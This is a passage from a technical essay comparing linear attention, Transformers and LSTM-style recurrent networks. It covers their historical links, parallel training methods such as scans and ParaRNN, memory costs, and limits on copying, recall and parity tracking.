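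The newsletter writer akmaier accepts that the two formulas match, but argues that having an idea in a 1991 report is "not the same thing as making that idea work" at today's scale. Akmaier also thinks it would be unfair to judge the early reports as if their authors had today's hardware, and ends up adopting Schmidhuber's own distinction that the inventor of a method deserves credit for inventing it and whoever made it popular deserves credit for that.

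Much of this dispute is about what "Transformer" means. If it means attention without a softmax, Schmidhuber is right, and algebra can prove it. But most people use the word for the whole 2017 design, and the 1991 network had only a version of the attention step. It therefore seems fairer to call that network an ancestor of the attention step than the first Transformer.

The linear Transformers of the 2020s also help show how much the lack of computing power held the idea back. They run the 1991 update rule inside the 2017 block on modern chips, and in the speech test this combination beat an LSTM. But Irie and Gershman write that the original linear Transformer performs far worse in practice than the softmax version. Irie co-authored the 2021 proof, so this criticism does not come from an opponent of the approach. Even with modern hardware and the rest of the Transformer built around it,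 the 1991 network would probably not have competed with today's language models.

### Adding gates leads back to the LSTM

One fault of simple addition is that it never clears the memory. The LSTM of 1997 had the same fault until Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the forget gate. Many recent versions of linear attention have a similar remedy, which shrinks the old state before adding to it:

$$S_t = \lambda_t\,S_{t-1} + \eta_t\,v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$$

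This has the same form as the LSTM's cell update. The decay $\lambda_t$ plays the part of the forget gate, $\eta_t$ that of the input gate, and the outer product takes the place of the candidate. Irie and Gershman show that several designs with unrelated names differ mainly in how they shrink the state:

| Design | Treatment of the old state |
|---|---|
| RetNet (2023) | Multiplies it by the same fixed number at every token |
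| Mamba-2 (2024) | Multiplies it by a number computed from the input |
| Gated linear attention (2024) | Computes a separate number for each row of the matrix |
| mLSTM, part of the xLSTM design (2024) | Computes a decay and also a write strength |
| Gated DeltaNet (2025) | Combines a decay with the delta rule |

In the example above, a decay of 0.5 before the third write would give the state (7.5, 10.5), so the first key would return 7.5. Decay fades everything in the memory equally, whereas the delta rule changes only what overlaps with the new key. Gated DeltaNet uses both, which may be why it does better than DeltaNet in language modelling. Irie and Gershman caution that this advantage may not carry over to other tasks, and found that decay hurt performance in some video games.

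Starting from the LSTM, three changes lead to gated linear attention:

- The gates and the candidate depend only on the current token, so the terms with $h_{t-1}$ disappear.
- An outer product of a value and a key replaces the candidate, which turns the cell state from a vector into a matrix.
- A query reads the state, in place of the output gate and the tanh.

If we make only the first change and use the token's vector as the candidate, we get the recurrence at the core of Mamba, a 2023 recurrent architecture. Irie and Gershman call it a "cell-only LSTM". Researchers had been proposing similar networks under other names since about 2016.

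Removing $h_{t-1}$ from the gates is the most consequential of these changes. It lets a chip train the network on all positions in parallel, but takes away some of what an LSTM can compute. A simple example is parity, the task of determining whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The network needs to keep one bit and flip it at every 1. An LSTM can do this because its gates can depend on the bit it has stored. Irie and Gershman report that models fail at this task if they can control the old state only through a decay. A decay multiplies the stored number by a value between 0 and 1, which can shrink the number but can't reverse its sign.

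The delta rule can reverse the sign of a number in the state if the write strength can go up to 2. If the state is (3, 5) and the layer writes the value 0 under the key (1, 0) with strength 2, the first number becomes $3 + 2\times(0-3) = -3$. Repeating the write brings it back to 3. A network that does this write at every 1 in the string stores the string's parity in the sign of a single number. DeltaNet models with this wider range of write strengths can solve parity.

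A linear Transformer without such additions is recurrent in form but lacks the abilities people associate with recurrent networks. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, found that many known results about what standard Transformers can compute apply directly to linear ones. The equivalence alone therefore doesn't restore the long chains of nonlinear steps that were lost when the Transformer dropped recurrence.

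### Why the softmax doesn't fit into a fixed-size state

Despite the title *Transformers are RNNs*, the Transformer behind ChatGPT is not one of these networks, because it uses the softmax. Katharopoulos and colleagues say that their equations can represent any Transformer in theory, including one with softmax attention. The trouble is the feature map this would take. The exponential is an infinite sum:

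$$\exp(q\cdot k) = 1 + (q\cdot k) + \frac{(q\cdot k)^2}{2} + \frac{(q\cdot k)^3}{6} + \dots$$

Writing this as $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$ requires a feature map that includes every entry of the key, every product of two entries, every product of three, and so on without end, so the state would need infinitely many numbers.

Stopping the sum early gives an approximation, but it can require a very large state. With keys of 64 numbers, the products of up to two entries make 2,145 features, and those of up to four make 814,385. With up to four, a head with values of length 64 would need a state of about 52 million numbers. The approximation is also worst for the strong matches that should dominate the average. The sum up to the fourth power gives 2.708 instead of 2.718 for a score of 1, but 297 instead of 2,981 for a score of 8.

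An approximate softmax might still be good enough. Katharopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which a polynomial worked as well as the exponential. However, they estimate that even a polynomial of degree two saves computation only when the text has more tokens than the square of the key length, which is 4,096 tokens for keys of 64 numbers. Other researchers used random features, which get closer to the exact softmax as more of them are used, but Irie and Gershman say that such methods do not perform well in practice.

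The small memory from before shows what a model loses without the exponential. Suppose it has stored 3, 5 and 10 under the same three keys, and the query is (20, 0). Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, softmax attention computes scores of 20, 0 and 12, gives the first key 99.97 percent of the weight, and returns 3.002. Linear attention with the normaliser returns $9/1.6$, or about 5.6. Lengthening the query brings the softmax output even closer to 3 but doesn't change the linear output, because the query's length cancels out of the fraction.

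A model can thus use the softmax to pick out one item from a large store. If a text has 10,000 distinct keys, a sharp enough query can recover any one of their values, while a state would have to hold all of them to do the same. Irie and Gershman point out that without the softmax, even a record that grows with every token is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size.

The equivalence supports both sides of the question of whether the Transformer was a modest change. A single operation separates the attention formula from a network published in 1991, which is strong evidence for the historical reading that the change was modest. The LSTM is also only a few changes away from that network. But the one operation that separates attention from the 1991 network determines whether a model can retrieve a particular item from a long text, and Irie and Gershman still find ordinary Transformers much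 better at this task.

### A recurrent network whose state keeps growing

There is another way to call the Transformer a recurrent network, and it keeps the softmax. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, define a network whose hidden state is a matrix with $g(t)$ rows after $t$ tokens. If $g(t)$ is always 1, this is an ordinary recurrent network. If $g(t) = t$, the state gains a row with every token, and a decoder-only Transformer fits the definition exactly. Its state is the key-value cache, the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens:

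$$K_t = \begin{pmatrix} K_{t-1} \\ k_t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V_t = \begin{pmatrix} V_{t-1} \\ v_t \end{pmatrix}$$

At each step, the layer takes the old state and the new token, adds a row to each matrix, and computes its output by attention over all the rows.

Whether a Transformer's state is bounded depends on whether we describe the architecture or the way people run it. Oren and colleagues argue that the architecture can process any number of tokens if there is enough memory, and that nothing in it discards a row of the state. But language models are trained on texts of a fixed maximum length and often do badly on longer ones. This context window, which Irie and Gershman stress, supports calling the state bounded.

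A more serious problem is that the definition excludes very little. If the state can be a complete record of the text, almost any model that reads from left to right counts as recurrent. The update is also trivial, since it leaves all the old rows unchanged. Describing the Transformer as recurrent is exact, but it does little to support the idea that the Transformer was a modest change. The description is mainly useful for showing that the difference from older recurrent networks lies in the size of the memory.

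Oren and colleagues also tested how much of this memory existing models need. Without further training, they capped each model's state and, once it was full, discarded the row with the lowest attention weight at each step. On full-length books, three families of models with about 7 billion weights came within 0.4 points of their usual perplexity while keeping 512 rows out of 4,096. Summarizing needed between an eighth and a quarter of the rows, and answering questions about details in scientific papers needed half. When GPT-4 compared stories from the capped and full models, the capped model lost 47 percent of comparisons with 256 rows, 19 percent with 512 and 6 percent with 1,024.

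They conclude that Transformers often behave like recurrent networks with a bounded state. But a state of 512 rows is still 512 times as large as that of an LSTM layer of the same width. The models were also trained with the full record available and used attention to choose which rows to keep. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network trained with a bounded state from the start would do as well.

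## Training in parallel: why LSTMs fell behind and how they can catch up

During training, the whole text is already available, so a Transformer can process every token of a 2,048-token text at once, while an LSTM has to compute each hidden state before it can start the next. Irie and Gershman note that the causal mask makes the Transformer's result the same as if it had processed the text in order.

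In each LSTM gate, a program can compute the term $Wx_t$ for every token at once, but it needs the result of the previous step to compute $Uh_{t-1}$. Backpropagation must also go one step at a time, from the last token to the first. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available.

### Equal operations, unequal time

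A modern GPU has about 10,000 cores, and a long chain of small steps leaves most of them idle (Gonzalez, 2026, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*). We can roughly estimate how much computing capacity this wastes for an LSTM layer with 1,024 units on a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second and reads 2 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, similar to NVIDIA's A100.

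The input matrices $W$ and the recurrent matrices $U$ each have 4.2 million weights in total. Applying either set to one token takes 8.4 million operations, or 0.03 microseconds, but fetching the set from memory takes 4.2 microseconds at two bytes per weight. The chip can fetch $W$ once and apply it to all 2,048 tokens in about 57 microseconds. If it has to fetch $U$ again at every step, applying $U$ to the same tokens takes 8.6 milliseconds, or 150 times as long, even though the FLOP count is the same.

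The usual remedy is to train on many texts at once, so that each fetch serves all of them. In this example, a batch of 150 texts would remove the waiting. But the texts and their intermediate results have to fit in memory, which Vaswani and colleagues gave as a reason batching doesn't solve the problem for long texts. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPU rarely has room for 16 texts when the model is large. The GPU's matrix units work on blocks of 16 rows, so with only four texts a standard program fills the other twelve rows with padding and wastes 75 percent of the recurrent computation.

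Programmers can also keep the recurrent weights in the small, fast memory beside each group of cores, but this only works for small matrices. With a large matrix, each group computes one piece of the new hidden state and needs all the others for the next step, so the groups have to exchange results through main memory thousands of times per text.

### Eight steps in three rounds

A recurrent network can avoid the waiting if its recurrence is linear:

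$$v_t = a_t\,v_{t-1} + b_t$$

Each step is a rule of the form "multiply by $a$, then add $b$". Two such rules in a row make another rule of the same form:

$$v_t = (a_t a_{t-1})\,v_{t-2} + (a_t b_{t-1} + b_t)$$

A program can therefore merge two steps into one before computing the value they apply to. A parallel scan does this for all positions at once, then merges the resulting rules again. Suppose $v$ starts at 0, every $a_t$ is 0.5, and the first row gives the eight values of $b_t$.

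| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b_t$ | 64 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After round 1 | 64 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After round 2 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| After round 3 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

1. In round 1, each position adds 0.5 times the number one place to its left. Its rule now covers two steps and multiplies by 0.25.
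2. In round 2, each position adds 0.25 times the number two places to its left. The rule now covers four steps and multiplies by 1/16.
3. In round 3, each position adds 1/16 of the number four places to its left. Step 7, for example, goes from 1 to $1 + 16/16 = 2$.

The last row is what we would get by going through the steps in order. Doubling the length adds only one round, so a text of $L$ tokens takes about $\log_2 L$ rounds, or 11 rounds for 2,048 tokens.

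The scan saves time by doing more work. Its three rounds contain 7, 6 and 4 merges, 17 in total, whereas going in order takes 7 steps after the first value. For 2,048 tokens, this version does about ten times as many merges as going in order takes steps. Gonzalez describes a version with fewer merges, which handles eight steps with 11 merges in five rounds.

The method is older than the LSTM. Gonzalez traces it to a 1973 paper by Harold Stone, who designed it for the ILLIAC IV, an early massively parallel computer. Two years later, Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung showed that parallel processors speed up linear recurrences but in general can't do the same for a large class of nonlinear ones.

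An ordinary LSTM is nonlinear. Even in a simple recurrent network, two steps give $\tanh(u\tanh(uh + x_1) + x_2)$, which no single tanh step can reproduce. Each further merge lengthens the formula, so the program can't store the result as a pair of numbers. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives this as the reason the scan at first seems useless for nonlinear networks.

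### minLSTM: gates that ignore the state

The LSTM's cell update looks like a linear recurrence, with the forget gate $f_t$ as $a_t$ and the gated candidate $i_t \odot z_t$ as $b_t$. But $f_t$, $i_t$ and $z_t$ all depend on $h_{t-1}$, so the program would need the scan's output to compute its inputs.

Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, removed this dependence. They also dropped the output gate and both uses of tanh, which leaves the minLSTM:

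$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t), \qquad h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + i_t \odot W_h x_t$$

On an older GPU with a batch of 64 texts, one training step of the minLSTM took 2.97 milliseconds for texts of 512 tokens and 3.41 milliseconds for texts of 4,096. That was 235 and 1,361 times as fast as an LSTM, which therefore needed about 0.7 and 4.6 seconds. The minLSTM has 15 to 38 percent as many weights as the LSTM, depending on the size of the state. The smaller size explains at most a factor of seven, and nearly all the rest of the speedup comes from running in parallel. The parallel scan used about 88 percent more memory.

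These speed-ups are larger than an engineer would see in practice, because PyTorch comes with a hand-optimised LSTM that is much faster than the one Feng and colleagues tested. They wrote both networks in ordinary PyTorch code to make the comparison even.

The simpler gates make a single layer much weaker. On a task that requires memorising some tokens and ignoring others, one minLSTM layer was right 37.6 percent of the time, two layers 85.7 percent and three layers 96.0 percent. The first layer's gates respond only to the current token. The second layer takes the first layer's states as input, so its gates can respond to earlier tokens too. Stacking layers restores some of what the LSTM lost, but not its ability to track parity over texts of any length.

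On Shakespeare's works, processed one character at a time, the minLSTM reached a test loss of 1.555 after 625 training steps, and a Transformer reached 1.547 after 2,000. The dataset is tiny and the Transformer eventually overfitted, so we can't conclude much about large models. The language test also didn't include a standard LSTM, so we don't know how much the simplification reduces quality.

In 2018, about a year after the Transformer, researchers could have built the minLSTM, a recurrent network that trains in parallel, on the same chips. Feng and colleagues credit Eric Martin and Chris Cundy with training linear recurrent networks by parallel scan that year, and say their own simplified GRU is the same as one of those networks with the activation function removed.

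### ParaRNN: guess every state, then correct the guesses

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, kept the state in the gates and found another way to run the network in parallel. Working at Apple, they built on methods that two groups, one of them their own, had published in 2023. Write one step of the network as $h_l = f(h_{l-1}, x_l)$. A text of $L$ tokens then gives $L$ equations with $L$ unknown states:

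$$h_1 - f(0, x_1) = 0, \quad h_2 - f(h_1, x_2) = 0, \quad \dots, \quad h_L - f(h_{L-1}, x_L) = 0$$

Newton's method solves such a system by replacing each curve with a straight line near the current guess, solving the straight-line version, and repeating from the new guess:

1. Guess every state at once. Danieli and colleagues start from the state the cell would produce if the previous state were zero.
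2. For each token, apply the cell to the guessed previous state. The result minus the guessed current state is the error $r_l$. Also compute the slope $J_l$, which says how much the cell's output changes when the previous state changes slightly.
3. Find the corrections $\delta_l$, which satisfy $\delta_l = J_l\,\delta_{l-1} + r_l$. This is a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can solve it.
4. Add the corrections to the guesses and go back to the second step.

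Take a network with one unit, $h_l = \tanh(0.5\,h_{l-1} + x_l)$, and the inputs 1, −1, 0.5 and 0.

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.7616 | −0.7616 | 0.4621 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0.7616 | −0.5506 | 0.2227 | 0.1135 |
| After round 2 | 0.7616 | −0.5506 | 0.2210 | 0.1101 |
| Computed in order | 0.7616 | −0.5506 | 0.2210 | 0.1101 |

In the first round, the second state is off by 0.2110. The third state has an error of its own, −0.3435, and its slope is 0.493, so its correction is $0.493 \times 0.2110 - 0.3435 = -0.2395$. This brings it from 0.4621 to 0.2227, already close to the true value.

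Each round of Newton's method makes at least one more state exact, so the method always finishes within $L$ rounds. That guarantee is useless in practice, because $L$ rounds would take longer than computing the states in order. Danieli and colleagues found that three rounds were enough for their networks, both before and after training. For a text of 2,048 tokens, three rounds with an 11-step scan in each take 33 sequential steps instead of 2,048. Backpropagation is linear once the states are known, so it needs only a single scan.

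Gonzalez proved that the number of Newton rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length if small differences between two states shrink as the network reads on. When those differences grow, as in a chaotic system, the method converges too slowly to be worth using. Gonzalez says all the parts of the method had existed for at least thirty years before anyone combined them in 2023, and attributes the delay partly to the separation between research fields and partly to hardware and software.

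In a network with 1,024 units, each slope is a matrix of about a million numbers, and merging two of them in the scan takes about a billion multiplications. Danieli and colleagues avoided this computation by making the recurrent matrices diagonal, so each unit receives only its own previous state. The MLP after the layer mixes the units' outputs. Their ParaLSTM also ties the input gate to the forget gate, a variant that had done about as well as the standard cell in the tests by Greff and colleagues.

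### An LSTM with seven billion weights

ParaRNN ran the cells up to 665 times as fast as plain step-by-step code. This made it practical to train them at sizes where nobody had tried classical recurrent networks. Danieli and colleagues trained the ParaLSTM, a similarly modified GRU called ParaGRU, a Transformer and Mamba2 at four sizes. At each size, all four models trained on the same number of tokens, from 10.5 billion for the smallest to 138 billion for the largest. The table gives their perplexity.

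| Weights | Transformer | ParaLSTM | ParaGRU | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 | 16.49 |
| 1.4 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 | 8.62 |

The ParaLSTM was 8 percent behind the Transformer at 400 million weights and 4 percent ahead at 7 billion, while training compute grew about 220-fold. Danieli and colleagues describe the gaps between architectures as stable across sizes, but in their own table the order reverses. This reversal is the best evidence so far for the counterfactual reading of the claim about scale, because it suggests that an LSTM-like cell can match a Transformer at predicting text once it can be trained in parallel.

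These results are uncertain for several reasons. Each comes from one run per size. The texts were only 2,048 tokens long, so the Transformer's access to distant tokens mattered less than it would in longer texts. The Transformer also did worse than Mamba2 at every size, which may mean it was a weak baseline. Results on multiple-choice tests were inconsistent across sizes. At 2.9 billion weights, the Transformer answered 31 percent of a set of difficult school science questions correctly, while the ParaLSTM answered 24 percent, about what guessing would give. At 7 billion, the ParaLSTM was ahead, with 37 percent to 34.

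The ParaLSTM also differs greatly from the LSTM of the 1990s. Danieli and colleagues replaced a Transformer's attention with their cell, keeping the MLPs and residual connections. They also added two parts from Mamba that the Transformer baseline lacked, a short convolution before the cell and a gated normalisation after it. The comparison therefore tests whether a Transformer-style model can do without attention, but doesn't show how a plain stack of LSTM layers would perform at this size.

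The Transformer was still the fastest to train. At 7 billion weights, one training step took 520 milliseconds for the Transformer, 613 for the ParaGRU and 715 for the ParaLSTM. On the same hardware and in the same time, the Transformer could have processed about 38 percent more text than the ParaLSTM, which would have narrowed the gap in perplexity or perhaps closed it.

Danieli and colleagues also tested single layers on small artificial tasks, with sequences of 100 items.

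| Task | Transformer | Mamba2 | ParaLSTM | ParaGRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the value stored with a key | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Look up an item's previous occurrence, read the next item, and repeat | 78% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | 53% | 51% | 100% | 100% |

The parity result is the clearest, because it came from the bare recurrent cell and random guessing would score 50 percent. It shows that even with diagonal matrices, the cell can do something a linear recurrence with ordinary decay can't. The recurrent cells could do the first two tasks only with the convolution and the rest of the block around them, so those results are weaker evidence about the LSTM itself.

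It is unclear how much of this ability the language models had. To keep the states from overflowing on long texts, Danieli and colleagues limited the size of the recurrent weights in the language models to 0.5. In the small tests, they had to remove a looser limit of 0.9 because it made parity harder to learn.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Mishra and colleagues doubt that Newton's method is the right solution. They argue that diagonal matrices make a nonlinear network much less powerful, and that nobody knows in advance how many rounds a new design will need, so running the network in order may be more efficient. Their own nonlinear network, the M²RNN, runs in order. Its state is a matrix, as in linear attention, and its matrix products fill the GPU's 16-row blocks even when the batch is small.

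They also trained a GRU step by step, which gives an independent check on ParaRNN. They trained all their models on 100 billion tokens. At about 410 million weights, the GRU's perplexity was 25.80 and the Transformer's was 23.32. In a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights, of which 1.1 billion were active for each token, the GRU's perplexity was 14.80 and the Transformer's was 14.94. As in ParaRNN, the Transformer was ahead at the smaller size and slightly behind at the larger one.

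In their speed measurements, with texts of 4,096 tokens, a carefully written step-by-step GRU processed about 12 billion tokens a day on eight GPUs, while the Transformer processed about 28 billion in a separate measurement. Good code had reduced the slowdown from processing tokens in order to a factor of about 2.2, compared with factors in the hundreds when plain code was used. If compute doubles every six months, a factor of 2.2 amounts to a delay of about seven months.

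Because M²RNN layers are slow, Mishra and colleagues recommend using only a few of them. Replacing one recurrent layer with an M²RNN layer in a 40-layer model that mixed attention with Gated DeltaNet lowered perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07 and kept training speed within 6 percent of the original.

*Switching Linear Attention* (2026) also suggests that parallel Newton methods are not yet the obvious choice. It describes how to apply them to a nonlinear recurrence whose state is a matrix, where an ordinary scan would have to store the whole matrix for every token. But all of its experiments used an optimised program that ran the recurrence sequentially.

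Gaudreault and Mao (2026), in *Parallel Recursive LSTM*, replaced left-to-right reading with a tree. An LSTM-like cell merges the states of neighbouring tokens, then merges the results in pairs, and so on up the tree, so the number of rounds again grows only with the logarithm of the length. Unlike a scan, the tree doesn't reproduce what an ordinary LSTM would compute, and the network has to learn how to merge states. They trained it on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500. It solved 6 of 15 artificial tasks, while the LSTM solved 5 and the Transformer 2. They did not test it on ordinary text.

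### Did the Transformer win a hardware lottery?

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's example of a possible loser is the capsule network, an image recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. Hooker also describes how an early win can become permanent. A new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for models that already have commercial uses.

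Gonzalez applies the idea to recurrent networks, arguing that they lost the lottery to architectures that were easier to run in parallel. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar case for why Transformers won. Graph neural networks pass information along the links between items, and a Transformer is one in which every token is linked to every other. This lets it run as a few large matrix multiplications, while sparser networks have fewer links to compute but take orders of magnitude longer to train on current hardware.

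Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. ParaRNN comes close to a test, because it removes most of the LSTM's disadvantage without changing the chip. The result supports the lottery explanation to some extent, since the modified LSTM predicted text about as well as the Transformer. But if the same kind of chip can train both, hardware alone can't have decided the outcome. Recurrent networks also lacked the right software, even though the parallel scan had been available since 1973. Hooker's definition includes software, so this is still a lottery in the essay's sense, but researchers could have changed its outcome with a few months of programming.

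The word "lottery" also makes the direction of hardware sound more accidental than it was. GPUs came from video games, but chip makers had a broader reason to favor parallel work. As Hooker notes, smaller transistors stopped reliably making general-purpose processors faster. After that, chip makers mostly had to add more units working side by side, and any method that couldn't use them would have missed most of the growth in compute. If we judge architectures by how well they turn additional hardware into better predictions, being easy to run in parallel is a real merit of the Transformer.

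Slow training doesn't explain everything the older networks do badly. Mishra and colleagues tested their models on six tasks that require finding information in a text. The GRU that had slightly beaten the Transformer on perplexity scored 25.2 on average, while the Transformer scored 45.5. Both had trained on the same tokens in the same order, so training the GRU on a faster chip would not have changed its score. Mishra and colleagues attribute the gap to the GRU's small state.

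## Memory: a fixed-size state against a growing record

The small state that probably held back the GRU in *M²RNN* is easy to compare with a Transformer's memory. Take a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each. For every token, each layer of a standard Transformer adds a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each to the key-value cache:

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 32 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 524{,}288\ \text{bytes} \approx 0.5\ \text{MB per token}$$

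After 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the cache takes up 52 GB. The weights take up 13 GB, and the cache outgrows them at about 25,000 tokens.

In an LSTM stack of the same shape, each layer has a cell state and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers each. Across all layers, these take up 0.5 MB, as much as the Transformer stores for one token, but the LSTM's total stays the same however long the text is.

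A GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold this Transformer's weights and the cache for one novel, or the LSTM's weights and the states for more than 100,000 novels. The GPU also has to read the Transformer's whole cache for every token it generates. At 2 trillion bytes a second, reading the 52 GB cache takes 26 milliseconds, while reading the LSTM's state takes a quarter of a microsecond.

### What a fixed number of bits can hold

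Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that a model with a fixed-size state can't copy arbitrarily long texts. Suppose the model reads a random string and then has to repeat it. Everything it writes depends on its state at the end of the string. A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values, so the model can give back at most $2^b$ different strings. With $D$ symbols there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$, so

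$$\text{share of strings copied correctly} \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

A state of 10 bits has 1,024 values, and there are about a million possible sequences of 20 coin tosses. The model can therefore get at most one sequence in 1,024 right. Adding weights doesn't help, since the limit depends only on the size of the state.

For realistic models, though, the limit is high. The LSTM stack above has 4.2 million bits of state. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the state has room for about 270,000 random tokens, and for more tokens of ordinary text, which is easier to compress. The proof therefore doesn't rule out this LSTM memorising a novel, but training would have to find an extremely compact code, while the Transformer can use 4.2 million bits for every token.

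Jelassi and colleagues also show how a two-layer Transformer can copy a string. It takes the last $n$ tokens it has written, finds the same $n$ tokens in the original, and writes the token that follows them. This can fail only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the original. For a random string of $L$ tokens drawn from an alphabet of size $D$, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2/D^n$, or less than 1 percent for 300 letters and $n = 5$. When the researchers planted repeated runs in the strings, a trained Transformer's accuracy began to drop once the runs reached five letters, so it had probably learned something close to this method.

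### Copying strings and searching phone books

In their main experiment, Jelassi and colleagues trained Transformers and Mamba models, each with about 160 million weights, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. An LSTM learned to copy shorter strings but didn't learn this task at all in the time available. The comparison is unequal, because the LSTM had only 40 million weights and the researchers couldn't get larger ones to train. But the LSTM's state was large enough to hold the string, and it failed to learn how to use it. A string of 300 random letters carries only about 1,400 bits, and a single layer of 100 LSTM cells already has 3,200 bits of state at 16-bit precision.

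They also trained models on strings of up to 50 letters until every model was perfect, then tested them on longer strings. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters. The Transformers got worse more gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded position, and one with an encoding designed for this task was still nearly perfect at 1,000 letters.

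Pretrained language models showed the same weakness. Jelassi and colleagues gave them a list of invented names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. With 70 or more entries in the list, a Transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both had trained on the same text, and Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than Transformers of the same size.

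Recurrent models did much better when the question came first. In one version of the task, the model received a short key, then a long string, and had to output what followed the key in the string. Models with a fixed-size state solved this perfectly on strings longer than those in training, because they could ignore everything that didn't match the key. A small state is mainly a handicap when the question comes after the string.

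### Recalling earlier pairs in ordinary text

Few people ask a language model to copy random letters, so it matters how often ordinary text requires this kind of memory. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights on the same mixed collection of text. Some used attention, and the others combined gates with convolutions along the text. Arora and colleagues put RWKV, which most people call a recurrent network, in the second group.

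They singled out tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier pair. For example, if a text has mentioned Tim Rice, the model should predict "Rice" when "Tim" appears again. They counted only pairs that were rare in the training data, so that the model couldn't simply have memorised them. The table gives perplexity for models with about 360 million weights.

| Model | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
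|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena (gated convolution) | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |

RWKV was nearly twice as bad as attention on the repeated pairs, but slightly better on the other tokens. Averaged over the models, these pairs accounted for 82 percent of the gap between attention and the alternatives, though they made up only 6.4 percent of the text. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion weights had a worse perplexity on the pairs (3.43) than an attention model with 70 million (2.41).

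Earlier laboratory tests had not revealed the problem because they required recall of only one pair per text, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols. Ordinary text requires many recalls at varying distances. A single ParaLSTM layer's perfect recall on sequences of 100 items is therefore weak evidence about recall in long documents. Arora and colleagues didn't test an LSTM, so their percentages apply to it only by analogy.

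### Tracking a changing state

Recurrent networks are better at keeping track of something that changes. The simplest example is parity, where the model must track whether it has read an odd number of 1s. Irie and colleagues trained small models on this task and tested them on strings of the same lengths as in training and on longer ones. They counted a string as correct only if the model got every answer along the way right.

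| Model | Lengths seen in training | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer | 47.1% | 0.1% |
| Transformer with linear attention | 77.9% | 0.2% |
| DeltaNet | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| DeltaNet with its output fed back into the next step | 100% | 100% |

The same Transformer perfectly recognised strings in which a run of a's precedes an equally long run of b's, so it could compare two counts. Parity is harder because attention computes averages. In a string of 1,000 symbols, changing a 0 to a 1 shifts the average by only 0.001 but reverses the answer.

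Linear recurrences fail for a different reason. Their usual updates can't reverse the sign of a stored number. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that no linear recurrence limited in this way can solve parity at every length on a computer with finite precision. When sign reversal was allowed, simple linear recurrences that had done no better than chance solved parity perfectly on strings of up to 256 symbols, after training on strings of at most 40.

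Theoretical results for Transformers depend on the version. Grazzi and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn that Transformers can't solve parity at every length. Irie and colleagues rely on a similar proof for Transformers without position encodings, but note that custom encodings can let a Transformer solve particular tasks.

One hidden layer of threshold units can compute parity for strings of a fixed length, so parity doesn't require one step per symbol. Let $h_k$ be 1 when the string has at least $k$ 1s, and 0 otherwise. Then $h_1 - h_2 + h_3 - \dots$ is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. This is the XOR network with more inputs, and longer strings only require a wider hidden layer. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is the class of problems that networks of threshold units can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of units.

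Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that Mamba and its predecessor S4 can't do anything outside this class. Earlier work had proved the same for Transformers. Mamba seems to go through a text step by step, but we can unroll its recurrence into a single sum:

$$h_t = \sum_{j \le t} \left(a_t\, a_{t-1} \cdots a_{j+1}\right) b_j$$

Each $a$ and $b$ depends only on the input at its own position. Threshold units can compute long products and sums of ordinary numbers in a fixed number of layers, so a few layers can replace the $t$ sequential steps. This doesn't work for an LSTM, because its gates at each step depend on the result of the previous step.

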